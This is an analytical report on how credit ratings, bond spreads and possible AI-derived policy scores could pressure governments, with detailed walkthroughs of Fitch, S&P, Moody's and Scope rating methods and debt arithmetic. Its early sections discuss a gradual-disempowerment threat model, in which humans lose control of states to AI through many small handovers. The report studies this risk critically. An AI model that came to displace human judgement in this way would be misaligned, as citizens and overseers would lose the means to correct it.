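# Credit ratings, bond spreads and AI-derived scores: how market pressure could remove human discretion

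## What is the argument, and what are ratings and bond spreads?

Governments usually spend more than they collect in taxes, and they borrow most of the difference by selling bonds to investors. The interest they pay depends on how confident those investors are of getting their money back. Many investors rely on a sovereign credit rating, an agency's letter grade for how likely a government is to repay its debt. When a rating falls, or when investors ask for more interest, a government may no longer be able to afford a policy it promised to voters. Economists use the term "market discipline" for the pressure investors put on a borrower's choices by charging more or stopping lending.

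Artificial intelligence could make that pressure stronger. In this report, an AI-derived score is any rating, ranking or forecast that comes wholly or mainly from an AI system and that people use to judge a decision or an institution. The argument that such scores could remove human discretion from public decisions has five steps.

1. An AI system produces a score of a government's policy, for instance a forecast of what a planned budget will do to growth and debt.
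2. Investors use the score when they decide whether to lend and at what price.
3. A government that chooses something other than what the score favours therefore pays more to borrow. This penalty is the cost of deviation.
4. Governments, facing that cost, mostly do what the score favours.
5. After years of complying, ministers, officials and voters lose the ability to judge such questions for themselves, and with it the means of noticing when the score is wrong.

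A government in steps three and four keeps all its legal powers. Parliament can still pass a budget that lowers the score. But the government has less discretion, meaning the practical ability of the people in charge to decide against a score or an adviser's recommendation.

The history of credit ratings is relevant to the second, third and fourth steps, though human analysts did the scoring. The fifth step is conjecture. The assumption throughout the argument that an AI-derived score would affect governments the way a credit rating does is also conjecture.

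### Bonds, yields and spreads

Suppose a Eurozone government sells a ten-year bond for €1,000. The government pays the holder €30 every year and returns the €1,000 at the end. A buyer who paid €1,000 earns 3% a year, and that annual return is the bond's yield.

Investors can resell the bond, and its price moves. Suppose they grow warier of this government and will now pay only €919 for the bond. A buyer at that price still receives €30 a year, plus a gain of €81 when the government repays the full €1,000. That is a yield of about 4% a year. Because the bond's payments are fixed, its yield rises when its price falls.

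If Germany's ten-year bond yields 2% throughout, the gap between the two countries' yields has widened from one percentage point to two. The gap between a government's bond yield and that of a safer benchmark, usually Germany's in the Eurozone, is called the spread. Traders measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so this spread went from 100 to 200. Changes in central bank interest rates tend to move all yields together, so traders watch the spread as well as the yield to get a rough idea of what investors think of this particular borrower.

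The government still pays only €30 a year on the old bond. Its costs rise the next time it borrows, since nobody will lend to it at 3% when its existing bonds yield 4%. On €50 billion of new ten-year borrowing, the extra percentage point costs €500 million a year for ten years. Phenomenal World's *Rating Sovereigns* (2022), an essay on why ratings have kept their influence, argues that even a couple of dozen basis points can make a tangible difference to a budget, given how much governments now owe. On the same €50 billion, 24 basis points would cost €120 million a year.

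### Ratings and the firms that issue them

Three private companies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, issue nearly all the sovereign ratings that matter to investors. S&P and Fitch grade from AAA, meaning practically no risk, down to D for default. Moody's writes its grades differently (Aaa, Aa1 and so on), and FX Empire's *Sovereign Credit Ratings* compares the scales. Each step on a scale, such as from A to A-, is called a notch. In 1997 South Korea's rating fell ten notches within four months, from AA- to B+, and it regained seven over the next six years.

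The lowest investment-grade rating, BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's), matters more than the other notches because many rules and mandates restrict holding bonds rated below it. If the government in the example slips from BBB- to BB+, some funds have to sell its bonds whatever their managers think of its prospects. This is mechanical reliance, which means acting on a score automatically, by rule or habit, without a separate judgement. The forced selling pushes the price down and the yield up. If the higher borrowing costs then weaken the public finances enough to justify the lower rating, the downgrade was self-fulfilling.

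A century ago, rating agencies often knew more than investors did, because they gathered facts about American railroad companies that investors had no other way of getting. Since the 1970s, according to Phenomenal World, the big institutional investors have had their own data and analysts, but they still use ratings as a shared standard in contracts. A pension fund's clients cannot check the riskiness of every bond the fund holds, so they write a minimum grade into its mandate. Investors who lend to each other against bonds use grades to settle which bonds are acceptable security without negotiating the question in each deal. David Beers of S&P called ratings a "common language of credit risk". Because thousands of contracts already rely on these ratings, a newcomer with somewhat better forecasts has little to offer, and several dozen registered competitors have barely reduced the three firms'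 dominance of sovereign ratings.

An AI-derived score's influence over governments would depend on whether funds' rules refer to it and how many investors trade on it. A score that predicted defaults much better than Moody's does could still have far less influence than a mediocre one named in thousands of mandates. Accuracy could help a score attract investors at first, but it isn't what keeps them using it.

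### Gradual disempowerment

The larger fear behind the argument comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes how humans could lose influence over economies, states and culture through many small handovers to AI, without a machine rebellion or sudden takeover. Each handover can look sensible to whoever makes it.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that large institutions serve people as well as they do for two reasons. The first is that people have explicit control, because they vote, strike, boycott, and choose what to buy. The second is that economies and states have always run on human labour and judgement, so they have had to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. For example, a government that needs taxes from skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs soldiers and police has to avoid orders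 they would refuse. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may be more important, and that people underrate it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income and depend less on taxing their citizens, are the closest thing to a test of the argument. They have less need to listen to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect many more states to become like this if AI does most of the work and most taxes come from its owners' profits. They add that the change would spread, because economic power brings political influence and political decisions shape the economy in turn. They think people could end up unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and that this condition could be permanent and could end in extinction. Critics dispute much of this, including whether a society that takes good advice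 from machines has lost control.

An appendix to the paper lists lobbying, campaign donations and corruption as ways economic power could reach the state. It also notes that politicians may favour powerful economic groups simply to keep their constituencies prosperous, which is close to market discipline. It does not mention government bonds or credit ratings. The comparison with ratings therefore adds a channel that needs no lobbyist or donor. A lender who has never met the finance minister and wants only repayment can make a policy more expensive by declining to buy a bond.

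The new channel also changes why governments follow AI advice. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Those politicians rely on the advice because it is useful, and they could stop. In the ratings version, a government that ignores the AI pays more to borrow.

The two accounts do not fit together perfectly, though. The rentier state is dangerous because it has plenty of money and does not need its people, but market discipline works on states that need to borrow. A government that collected huge revenues from AI companies might hardly borrow at all, so a bad score would cost it little. The bond channel could therefore fade where the paper's main mechanism is strongest. It seems most likely to matter early, while states still depend on ordinary taxes and debt, and in countries with few AI companies to tax.

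### Markets, bureaucracies and machines

*The Third Artificial Intelligence* (O'Reilly, 2026) comes closer to treating AI and the bond market together. The May 2026 essay by Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, grew out of a dinner at which Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, asked whether markets would continue to discipline the state or the reverse. O'Reilly answers that capital markets still have more power in the West, where governments borrow at rates the bond market sets, and politicians who displease investors face capital flight and pressure on the currency. In China, he argues, Xi Jinping has at least partly reversed this relationship. O'Reilly then considers what happens once AI enters the contest, first as a tool of both sides and later perhaps as an independent force.

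O'Reilly predicts that investors will adopt AI faster than governments, and that "AI-augmented capital" will therefore discipline states even more powerfully than capital does now. He asserts this more than he tests it. His main evidence is that machines now initiate about three-quarters of American stock trading. That figure doesn't cover government bonds, and a program can trade quickly without assessing a country's pension policy. Faster trading might let investors punish a government sooner but no more severely. The essay doesn't mention ratings, although they are the obvious example of a score that investors already use to judge governments.

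The historical part of the essay is stronger. Drawing on the economist Albert Hirschman, O'Reilly recalls that many seventeenth- and eighteenth-century thinkers welcomed commerce as a restraint on the passions of princes, because a ruler who wrecked trade would impoverish his own kingdom. Plenty of people still see market discipline as a benefit. But the discipline that stops a reckless ruler can also stop a popular reform, so anyone who wants to keep the check on rulers has to explain how to tell the two cases apart. O'Reilly worries that people will now place the same trust in the rationality of machines and exchange "one form of unfreedom for another".

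The essay takes its title from an idea in Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*. Danzig proposes that people have lived with artificial intelligences for centuries. Markets and bureaucracies, like computers, process more information than any one mind could, and they manage it by stripping the world down: to prices, to entries on a form, to digits. They then act on patterns without an account of causes. A falling barometer goes with rain and does not produce it, and in the same way a bond price can fall without anyone being able to show which policy brought it down. (Danzig thought in 2022 that machine learning would share this blindness to causes. That has dated badly, but most of the comparison survives without it.)

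A credit rating already combines two of Danzig's three systems, bureaucracy and markets. Analysts inside a firm apply a written method, as officials do, and a market responds to the resulting letter grade. An AI-derived score would add the third system, machine intelligence. Danzig expected markets to adopt it faster than bureaucracies would, because markets reward speed and bureaucracies value predictability. He thought the most pressing concerns would be about how these two older systems use the new one.

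He also distinguishes the people who use such a system from the people it judges. Users accept not understanding it, as drivers do with an automatic gearbox, but the people it judges resent being misread. If the same distinction is applied to bonds, the investor is the user and the government is judged, so the investors whose trades would give an AI-derived score its influence have the least reason to ask how it works. Danzig himself cites the AAA labels on mortgage bonds before the 2008 crash as a reminder of what mislabelled data can do. He is fairly hopeful about the response to such failures, because regulators have stepped in after repeated financial disasters. He expects them to do the same with machines, though with much less time to get the rules right.

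In its account of how control erodes, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that those who refuse AI guidance will fall behind those who accept it, and that market pressures will leave them little choice but to go along. Each gain in efficiency will then deepen the dependence, until removing AI would be like switching off the power grid. The five-step argument is a similar forecast, but with pressure from lenders instead of competitors.

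### Which steps have evidence

The first step requires very little, since anyone can have a current AI system grade a budget. It is not yet known whether a lender would pay attention to the grade.

Ratings provide strong evidence for the second step, since investors do act on a shared score, often because a contract obliges them to. The evidence for AI is thinner. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined how share prices responded to news of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The reactions clustered around which work the agents could take over and what modernising would cost. The paper interprets this as a sign of "bounded autonomy", with AI rearranging work inside financial institutions before it displaces any regulated authority. That counts against the picture of a stand-alone AI system to which all investors defer. But AI could still gain influence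 less visibly, through existing rating agencies. If an agency let AI do most of its analysis, its ratings would become AI-derived scores, and every mandate that names the agency would apply to them unchanged.

Evidence on credit ratings supports the third step, though the size of the effect is harder to establish than its direction. *Dancing to Their Tune*, a report from Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of the agencies, cites research showing a statistically significant link between yields and the agencies' assessments. The report also finds that the burden is heavier in the Global South. Some of the movement in yields would happen without the ratings, since agencies and investors respond to the same bad news.

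A more basic problem with extending this step to AI is that a credit rating assesses only whether the lender will be repaid, while an AI-derived score of a policy might assess something else, such as whether a school reform will help children learn. Bondholders have no reason to demand higher interest because of a poor score on that. The step works only when the score bears on repayment or inflation, or when investors expect other investors to trade on it. That includes budgets, pensions, taxes and banking rules, but excludes a large part of what governments do.

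The fourth step is that governments bend to ratings, and they do seem to. Basu and Sun (2022) observe that states change policies to move up the rankings and avoid others they would like to adopt for fear of a downgrade, even though it is not evident that the agencies have any secret information. In a 1996 interview, recalled in Euromoney's *Can anything cut the power of the rating agencies?*, the columnist Thomas Friedman called the United States and Moody's the world's two superpowers. How much ratings influence governments is disputed, especially in the case of the Eurozone crisis, when governments had several reasons to cut spending. There is no comparable record of governments responding to AI-derived scores.

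The best argument for the fifth step is what Kulveit and colleagues, writing about the economy, call anticipatory disinvestment. Once people expect a machine to take over a task, they stop paying to train humans for it, and the skill declines before the machine has fully taken over. A finance ministry that expected to follow the score whatever its own economists concluded might well hire fewer economists. This is a reasonable guess, but the history of ratings gives it little support. Investors who have relied on ratings for decades kept the ability to analyse a government's debt. They built large research departments, but many of them still had to sell when a rating changed, whatever their own analysts thought.

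## How is a country's credit rating decided, and which policies does it penalise?

To produce the rating that can force those sales, analysts at the large agencies put economic data through a model or scorecard, consider what the result misses, and make a recommendation to a committee, which decides. Fitch's method is useful to examine in detail because its country reports print nearly every number. *FITCH RATING*, an explainer from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), ranks the method among the easiest to understand, but repeats a complaint that Fitch does not disclose all its data sources.

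### From economic data to a model result

Fitch confirmed Finland's rating at AA in July 2026, and Fitch Ratings' *Finland* (2026) shows the full calculation. Fitch uses a regression model with 18 inputs. It multiplies each input by a coefficient that is the same for every country, then adds the products to a constant. The result is measured in rating notches.

| Input | Finland's value | Coefficient | Notches |
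| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governance (percentile rank) | 95.1 | 0.079 | +7.51 |
| GDP per person (percentile rank) | 85.1 | 0.037 | +3.13 |
| Reserve-currency score (0 to 4.5) | 3.1 | 0.484 | +1.51 |
| Share of world GDP (natural logarithm) | −1.3 | 0.645 | −0.82 |
| Government debt (% of GDP, three-year average) | 90.2 | −0.023 | −2.10 |
| The other 13 inputs together | | | +0.24 |
| Constant | | | +4.88 |
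| Total | | | 14.36 |

(The published figures are rounded, so they don't multiply and add up exactly.) A total of 14.36 corresponds to AA.

Finland's debt, at 90% of GDP (the country's annual output), lowers its rating by about two notches in the model. Debt would have to rise by roughly another 43 percentage points of GDP to lower the rating by one more. The deficit has little direct effect. Finland's averages 4.1% of GDP, and balancing the budget would raise the rating by only 0.16 of a notch. One budget therefore barely changes the model's result unless the total is already near the boundary between two grades, but years of deficits do change it because they add to the debt.

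Governance has the largest weight, 22%. The governance score combines six World Bank indicators, including corruption, the rule of law and political stability. Serbia, at the 44th percentile, gets about four notches less from this score than Finland does. A finance minister can do little to change the score within a year or two.

None of the 18 inputs to Fitch's model measures pensions, tax levels or the party in power. High taxes could even raise a rating slightly, since one input is interest payments as a share of government revenue. If Fitch penalises welfare states or left-wing governments as such, it must do so mostly through the judgement applied after the model, or through inputs that correlate with them. The model also involves judgement, because its output is a grade rather than a probability of default, so its coefficients presumably carry forward how earlier committees weighed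 the same factors.

### What analysts and committees change

Fitch's analysts can then propose what the agency calls a qualitative overlay, an adjustment of up to three notches in either direction for factors the model does not capture. They proposed none for Finland. The committee made no adjustment to the model's result at any of the ten reviews from April 2022 to July 2026, including in July 2025, when the model's result and the rating both fell from AA+ to AA.

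Serbia's rating, which Fitch also reviewed in July 2026, came out differently. The steps appear in Fitch Ratings' *Fitch Affirms Serbia at 'BB+'; Outlook Positive* (2026):

- The model's result was BBB-.
- The committee took off one notch for "a high level of domestic political uncertainty" and remaining geopolitical risks.
- The final rating was BB+.

Human judgement therefore lowered Serbia's rating by one notch, which kept it below investment grade. Political stability is already one of the World Bank indicators in the model, so Serbia could complain that Fitch counts it twice. Fitch would reply that the overlay accounts for future risks. President Vučić had suggested that early elections were likely by the end of the year, and Fitch thought protests might return around the vote and hurt growth and foreign-exchange reserves.

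The committee that makes such a decision normally has five to nine voting members, according to Fitch Ratings' *The Rating Process* (2023), and at least one usually comes from outside the analysts' own sector or region. Members have to reach a consensus. Anyone who can't accept it must appeal, and a new committee with at least two new members then hears the case, typically within two business days. A majority can settle the matter only at a second appeal. Fitch keeps no record of individual votes or views unless a member appeals, so an outsider cannot tell how readily the members agreed on Serbia's lost notch.

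The government being rated sees a draft, usually at least 24 hours before publication, to correct facts and spot confidential information. It can request an appeal, but Fitch grants one only if the government provides new and relevant information, so disagreeing with the committee's judgement is not enough.

Committees can also ignore a change of grade that results from a tiny movement in the model's result if they think it is temporary, or if it comes from Fitch's yearly re-estimation of the coefficients. They can decide not to use the model at all for very weak borrowers. Fitch Ratings' *Fitch Upgrades Maldives to 'CCC-' from 'CC'* (2026) records a model result of CCC+, two notches above the CCC- that the committee chose without the model.

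The agency also writes the rules its committees follow. In April 2026 Fitch clarified when a government could postpone payments under a pre-agreed "debt pause" clause without Fitch automatically calling it a default. The United Nations University commentary *Fitch's Recent Revision Signals a Notable Shift in Sovereign Debt Governance* argues that this could matter a good deal to countries hit by disasters. Fitch, however, described the revision as immaterial and expected no immediate rating changes.

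### Where judgement enters at other agencies

S&P puts more of the judgement at the start. Its analysts score a country from 1 (strongest) to 6 on its institutions, economy, external position, public finances and monetary policy. They average the first two scores into one profile and the other three into a second, then look up the pair in a table, according to S&P Global Ratings' *How We Rate Sovereigns* (2019). In April 2026 Germany got 2 for institutions and 1 for its economy, an average of 1.5. It got 1 for its external position, 3.5 for public finances (itself an average) and 2 for monetary policy, an average of about 2.2. That pair gives "aaa", and the committee made no further adjustment, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Germany 'AAA/A-1+' Ratings Affirmed; Outlook Stable* (2026).

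S&P expects most final ratings to fall within one notch of the rating given by the table. But the score for institutions, which feeds into the table, is already partly a matter of opinion, so counting only the notches a committee adds at the end would understate how much people contributed.

Moody's sets out its approach in *Sovereigns* (2022). Analysts combine economic strength and institutions with equal weight, then factor in the public finances, and then the country's exposure to sudden events such as a banking crisis. The scorecard produces a three-notch range, and the final rating is "often but not always" within it. Analysts can also adjust individual scores, by as many as nine notches for economic strength.

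Scope Ratings (2026), a smaller European agency, makes finer adjustments. Its model gave Finland "aa" in July 2026. Analysts subtracted a third of a notch for the domestic economy and added a third each for environmental and social factors, a net gain of one third. Scope Ratings rounds the total to the nearest whole notch, so Finland stayed at AA, though another third would have raised it to AA+. The model also gave Austria "aa", but analysts added a third of a notch each for the external position and financial stability. This rounded up to a whole notch, so Scope Ratings graded Austria AA+ in September.

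Scope advertises this way of publishing its adjustments as having no "black box". Readers can see exactly where human opinion entered the rating and how small a judgement can decide the grade.

### The welfare state in the ratings

Two Gulf states, Kuwait and Qatar, show what a committee may be looking for when it departs from the model. Kuwait's government had net foreign assets of about 650% of GDP in 2025, and the model's result was AA+. The committee lowered this by two notches to AA-, according to Fitch Ratings' *Fitch Affirms Kuwait at 'AA-'; Outlook Stable* (2026). It deducted one notch for a lack of action on long-term budget problems, which it traced to dependence on oil, "a generous welfare state and a large public sector", and the other mainly for subsidies and wages that are hard to cut. Qatar's model result was AA-, and Fitch Ratings added a notch, partly for "a flexible spending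 structure". Qatar therefore ended one notch above Kuwait, although the model had placed it two notches below.

In *Entitlements in the crosshairs*, the political scientists Zsófia Barta and Alison Johnston (2019) looked for the same pattern across 23 rich democracies, comparing the ratings that S&P, Moody's and Fitch gave them between 1995 and 2014 with how they spent their money. They used a Tobit model, a form of regression suited to outcomes with a ceiling, because no country can score above AAA. Entitlements are payments that people have a legal right to receive, such as pensions, unemployment benefit and sickness pay. Other things being equal, countries that spent more on them had lower ratings from all three agencies, by an amount Barta and Johnston call sizeable. Spending on public employees' wages, or on services such as health and education, brought no consistent penalty.

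The agencies did not mark down all of these, so a dislike of big government alone can't explain their ratings. Barta and Johnston think the difference is how quickly a government can cut the spending. A finance ministry can freeze hiring in a bad year, but cutting pensions takes a new law, which most voters usually oppose. Spending on unemployment benefits rises automatically in a recession. In their own documents, the agencies put great weight on "fiscal flexibility", meaning a government's ability to cut spending soon after a shock whatever the social or political effect. Kuwait fits this explanation, because the committee did penalise public wages there and the reason it gave was that they are hard to cut.

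Agencies care so much about flexibility because investors follow rules that refer to ratings. A downgrade can force these investors to sell, which is expensive, so they want ratings to stay stable. But an agency that seldom changes its ratings may have to cut one by several notches at once when a country's finances suddenly worsen, which damages the agency's reputation. Barta and Johnston argue that agencies insure themselves against this by giving countries with rigid budgets, such as those with generous pensions, a permanently lower rating than their present finances deserve.

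To test this, they used an error-correction model, which separates short-run movements from a lasting relationship. If the low rating is insurance, it should be associated with a high level of entitlements over the long run, and a recent increase in them should matter less. S&P's penalty was entirely long-run. Fitch and Moody's also reacted in the short run, but by too little to matter in practice. These results fit the insurance explanation, but they would also fit an agency that had a settled dislike of pensions and was slow to act on it.

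An AI-derived score might not need such a cushion, since a system could update it daily. Countries with rigid budgets would then avoid a permanent penalty, but funds required to act on every change would find such a score much harder to cope with.

### Taxes, parties and slow decisions

Barta and Johnston's later book goes beyond entitlements. In *The Logic of Credit*, a lecture on the book, Barta (2024) lists penalties for generous entitlements, centre-left governments, heavy taxation and institutions that require consensus. Agencies' concern for flexibility could explain much of this list. A government that already taxes heavily has less room to raise taxes in an emergency, and a coalition that must consult everyone will act late. The penalty for centre-left governments is harder to explain this way. Agencies may expect such governments to spend more, but a government's budget is a much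 better guide to its spending than its political label.

Some of the reasoning appears in current reports. S&P scored Germany's institutions 2 instead of 1 partly because the need to coordinate with the rest of the euro area might delay a response to trouble. In the top category of Moody's scorecard for institutions, independent bodies such as fiscal councils (panels of unelected experts who check the government's budget plans) "have a strong voice in the policymaking process". A country can therefore earn a better score by giving unelected experts more influence over its budget. That may well make repayment safer, but it is also a choice about how a democracy should work.

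Not every judgement leans to the right. In its Finland report, Fitch attributes the widening deficit to tax cuts as well as to fighter jets and interest costs. Its forecast does assume, however, that whoever wins the April 2027 election will tighten the budget. Finnish voters remain free to elect a government that does the opposite, but Fitch names a failure to tighten as a possible cause of a downgrade.

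Such warnings are common. Barta and Makszin (2020), in *The strings of the 'golden straightjacket'*, analysed 635 reports that S&P issued on 40 European countries between 1999 and 2012. They counted terms to do with politics, policy, the economy and public finances, and found that politics and policy made up over a third of the substantive content. S&P commented on welfare reform, privatisation and market liberalisation, as well as debt, in both rich and poor countries. Before the financial crisis, it paid much less attention to politics, such as elections and quarrels within a government, in rich countries and in those that joined the EU in 2004. After the crisis, it no longer gave any country this lighter scrutiny.

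Barta and Makszin call this definitive evidence that agencies scrutinise political choices, and that conclusion is hard to dispute. The word counts are weaker evidence of what changed the ratings, because they cannot separate the reasons for a decision from background. Analysts might discuss a pension reform at length because readers expect it. The counts also don't show whether S&P approved of a policy because it was right-wing or because it saved money.

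### Prediction or political preference?

The agencies argue that these features affect repayment. S&P says it assesses institutions because they affect whether a country keeps its finances sustainable, grows steadily and copes with shocks. It also considers the country's "debt repayment culture", because a government that can pay may still choose not to. Moody's has claimed to be "agnostic" about whether a government balances its budget by raising taxes or cutting spending. Lenders have good reason to ask how a borrower would behave in a crisis, and an agency that ignored politics would fail to predict some defaults. But if heavy taxation lowers a rating, how a government balances its budget matters more than Moody's claim suggests.

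Default rates would be the cleanest test of whether agencies are too hard on welfare states. If they are, countries with generous pensions should default less often than other countries with the same rating, and if the penalties are accurate, the rates should be about the same. But rich countries almost never default. Greece in 2012 is close to the only example since 1995.

Researchers could instead look at public finances after a shock such as the 2008 crash. If debt rose faster in countries with large entitlements than in others that lost as much output, the agencies were right to worry about rigid spending, whatever their own politics. Researchers could also check whether debt grew more under the centre-left governments that agencies marked down than under other governments that started with the same debt and growth. If it did not, the agencies were acting on a preference or a mistaken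 stereotype. But the comparison would have to allow for downgrades that themselves increased debt by making borrowing more expensive.

Barta and Johnston also compared ratings with bond spreads. Entitlements were still associated with lower ratings after they controlled for spreads, but were not associated with spreads after they controlled for ratings. They conclude that the agencies, not the market, are averse to entitlements. If so, agencies create market pressure that investors would not have applied on their own. But investors may instead rely on the agencies to study pension systems and take the risk into account through the rating. Spreads would then show no separate effect of entitlements even if the risk were real.

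An agency could come closer to an answer by giving separate groups of analysts the same file on an invented country and changing only the governing party. Any difference in the average grade would have to come from the party named in the file. An AI system would be easier to test this way than a committee, because a tester could run it thousands of times with one detail changed and without carrying over its earlier answers.

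Barta and Johnston's data end in 2014, but S&P's current criteria date from 2017, Moody's methodology from 2022 and Fitch's criteria from April 2026, so the size of the penalty may have changed. The Kuwait decision of August 2026 suggests that the reasoning behind it has not. In *Rating Politics*, a summary of the book, Barta (2024) also argues that the penalties could weaken growth and social stability, and therefore a country's ability to repay. If so, the agencies would be failing by their own standard. This is a much stronger claim than saying that a penalty exists, and neither a lower rating for pensioners' states nor a word count establishes it.

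### The trouble with scoring institutions

Much of the recent criticism concerns how agencies measure governance. NatureFinance's *Getting institutional assessments right* (2026) accepts that institutions matter to repayment but calls the scores opaque and inconsistently applied. Many scores rely on surveys of how people perceive a country, which can be slow to reflect reform. The World Bank's governance indicators, which supply the most heavily weighted input in Fitch's model, were never meant to predict default. If perceptions of a country are out of date or prejudiced, the error enters the calculation as data before any committee meets.

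NatureFinance wants rating agencies to tie their scores to default risk and to give credit for preparing for climate disasters. It campaigns on climate and nature, so it has an interest in the second proposal, although a country that can recover from a hurricane is probably a safer borrower. It also recommends AI-enabled tools to reduce bias and make the scores more consistent. Consistency would be easier to achieve than less bias, because a system trained on past ratings would apply past committees' penalties to every country, whether or not they were justified. Training it on defaults would avoid that, but there are few sovereign defaults to learn from and hardly any in countries with large welfare states.

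## How does a worse score limit what a government can do?

A lower grade takes no money from a government directly. The damage comes when investors ask for more interest, and its size depends on how much the government owes and how soon it has to borrow again. Economists calculate it with a short equation:

> change in debt ratio = (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio − primary surplus

- The debt ratio is government debt divided by GDP.
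- The interest rate is the average rate the government pays on all its debt, old bonds included.
- The growth rate is the yearly increase in GDP, without any adjustment for inflation. It matters because the same debt is a smaller share of a larger economy.
- The primary surplus is what the government collects minus what it spends, leaving out interest.

(The exact version divides the bracket by one plus the growth rate, which changes little when growth is moderate.)

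Suppose a government has debt of 120% of GDP, and its interest rate and growth rate are both 3%. The bracket is then zero, and the debt ratio stays the same as long as taxes cover all spending other than interest. Now suppose investors demand one percentage point more on new bonds. If the government refinances 15% of its debt each year, it sells bonds worth 18% of GDP at the higher rate in the first year and pays extra interest of 0.18% of GDP. The extra interest rises to 0.36% in the second year and levels off at 1.2% a year after about seven years, when all the old bonds have matured. In an economy of €250 billion, the extra cost is €450 million in the first year and eventually €3 billion a year.

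By then the government would need a primary surplus of 1.2% of GDP, from higher taxes or lower spending, to hold its debt ratio steady. But most governments do not last seven years. If a finance minister accepts the extra point to keep an election promise, the cost in the fourth year is 0.72% of GDP, and a successor bears the rest.

Slower growth raises the debt ratio sooner. Losing one percentage point of growth adds 1.2 points to the ratio in the first year, because it affects the whole debt at once. Cutting spending in response to higher borrowing costs can therefore raise the debt ratio for a while, if the cuts slow the economy enough.

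The same arithmetic suggests that higher interest alone seldom makes a downgrade self-fulfilling. If the government in the example does nothing, seven years of extra interest add about five points to its debt ratio. In Fitch's model, that increase lowers a rating by roughly a tenth of a notch. Higher interest payments also lower the rating directly, but the two effects together would probably amount to much less than a notch.

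A refusal to lend is much more dangerous. This government has to find buyers for bonds worth 18% of GDP every year just to replace the ones that mature. If investors stop buying, no tax increase could raise that much in time, and the government defaults even though it could have afforded its debts at an interest rate of 3% or even 4%.

### Why investors act on a score

Investors may learn something new from a score. A fund that holds forty countries' bonds cannot study every pension system, so a downgrade may alert it to a problem its analysts missed. This effect depends on the score's accuracy, because investors will stop using a score they find uninformative. The effect should be smaller for countries that many analysts already follow.

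Investors can also use a score to guess what other investors will do. An investor who trusts the government still loses money if everyone else sells, and may never be repaid if nobody else will refinance the debt. A published grade is therefore useful even to an investor who thinks it is wrong, if others watch it. Arnoud Boot, Todd Milbourn and Anjolein Schmeits modelled this for companies in *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms* (2006). In their model, a reassuring grade can help by leading investors to expect that others will keep lending.

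Rules and mandates force investors to act regardless of what they know or believe, as with the funds that have to sell at BB+. Rules matter mostly at a few thresholds, whereas new information should matter at every notch. Rules also make other investors easier to predict, because everyone knows in advance which grade triggers forced sales. Economists disagree about how much a typical one-notch downgrade adds to yields, and an average would hide the jumps at these thresholds.

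### Two outcomes from the same economy

In *Servicing the Public Debt* (1988), the economist Guillermo Calvo showed how investors' expectations can determine whether a government repays. In a simplified version of his argument, a government borrows €100 billion for a year from lenders who want €100 billion back on average. Next year it will be able to pay up to €140 billion in normal times and up to €105 billion in a recession. The chance of a recession is one in five. If the government owes more than it can pay, it defaults and the lenders get nothing.

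Suppose lenders expect the government to repay them even in a recession. They ask for €100 billion, which the government can pay even then, so they are right. Now suppose they expect it to default if there is a recession. To get €100 billion on average, they have to ask for €125 billion, because they expect to be paid only four times out of five. The government can pay only €105 billion in a recession, so it defaults if one happens, and these lenders are right too. The economy and the chance of recession are the same in both cases.

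This works only for a government with middling finances. A government that could pay €130 billion in a recession would repay its lenders even if they were frightened, while one that could pay only €90 billion would default in a recession even if they were calm. Between those levels, anything that changes what lenders expect of each other can change whether the government defaults, and a downgrade is an obvious candidate.

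Gärtner and Griesbach (2017), in *Rating agencies, self-fulfilling prophecy and multiple equilibria*, built ratings into a model of this kind and estimated it using data from 25 mostly rich countries from 1999 to 2011. The model has two curves. The rating curve is a straight line showing the rating a country gets at each interest rate, given its debt, deficit, income and growth. Higher interest means a worse rating. The interest-rate curve shows what investors charge at each rating, and it gets steeper as ratings worsen. Gärtner and Griesbach number the grades from 1 for AAA to 21 for default and relate interest rates to the cube of that number. The cube rises by 7 from grade 1 to 2 and by 331 from grade 10 to 11, the step from BBB- to BB+, so in the model losing investment grade raises interest rates about 47 times as much as losing AAA.

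For an average country in the data, the curves cross twice. At the first crossing, the rating is good and interest is low. If an agency downgrades a country there by mistake, the country's interest rate rises too little to justify the new grade, and the rating recovers. The second crossing is at a much worse rating. Beyond it, a mistaken downgrade raises interest by more than enough to justify itself, so more downgrades follow until the country defaults. Countries with very strong finances have only the good outcome, and those with very weak finances have only default.

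The cubed ratings account for about 80% of the differences in interest rates across countries and years, but this doesn't establish that ratings moved the rates, because agencies and investors react to the same news. The steep part of the curve also depends on the few rich countries that had low grades, several of them in the middle of a crisis. In Ireland, for example, cause and effect are hard to separate. Fitch graded the country BBB+ in 2010, six notches below the AA+ that the curves implied from its public finances. The Irish government had guaranteed €440 billion of bank liabilities, and the curves included the banks' losses only as they reached the budget, so the grade was less of an overreaction than the gap suggests. But Fitch also gave Ireland's loss of affordable borrowing as one of its reasons, so the grade was partly a response to interest rates that earlier downgrades had probably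 helped to raise.

*Collateral Framework* (Lengwiler and Orphanides, 2023) adds a rule that forces action, which neither of the previous models needs. When banks need cash quickly, they borrow it from the central bank and pledge assets as collateral, which the central bank can keep if they don't repay. Banks will accept a lower yield on a bond they can always pledge, and they want a higher yield if the central bank stops accepting it.

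In their numerical example, the government borrows 40 out of every 100 in bank deposits, and the other 60 goes into business loans that produce output of 66. If the central bank accepts government bonds, banks buy them at zero interest, and the government owes 40, or 61% of output. If the central bank refuses the bonds, banks want the 10% they earn on business loans, and the government owes 44, or 67%.

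Suppose the central bank accepts bonds only from a government whose debt is below 64% of output. Lengwiler and Orphanides use this debt limit as a stand-in for a minimum rating. If banks expect the bonds to qualify, they charge nothing, debt comes to 61%, and the bonds qualify. If banks expect the bonds not to qualify, they charge 10%, debt comes to 67%, and the bonds do not qualify. The limit therefore makes two outcomes possible, and which one occurs depends on what the banks expect.

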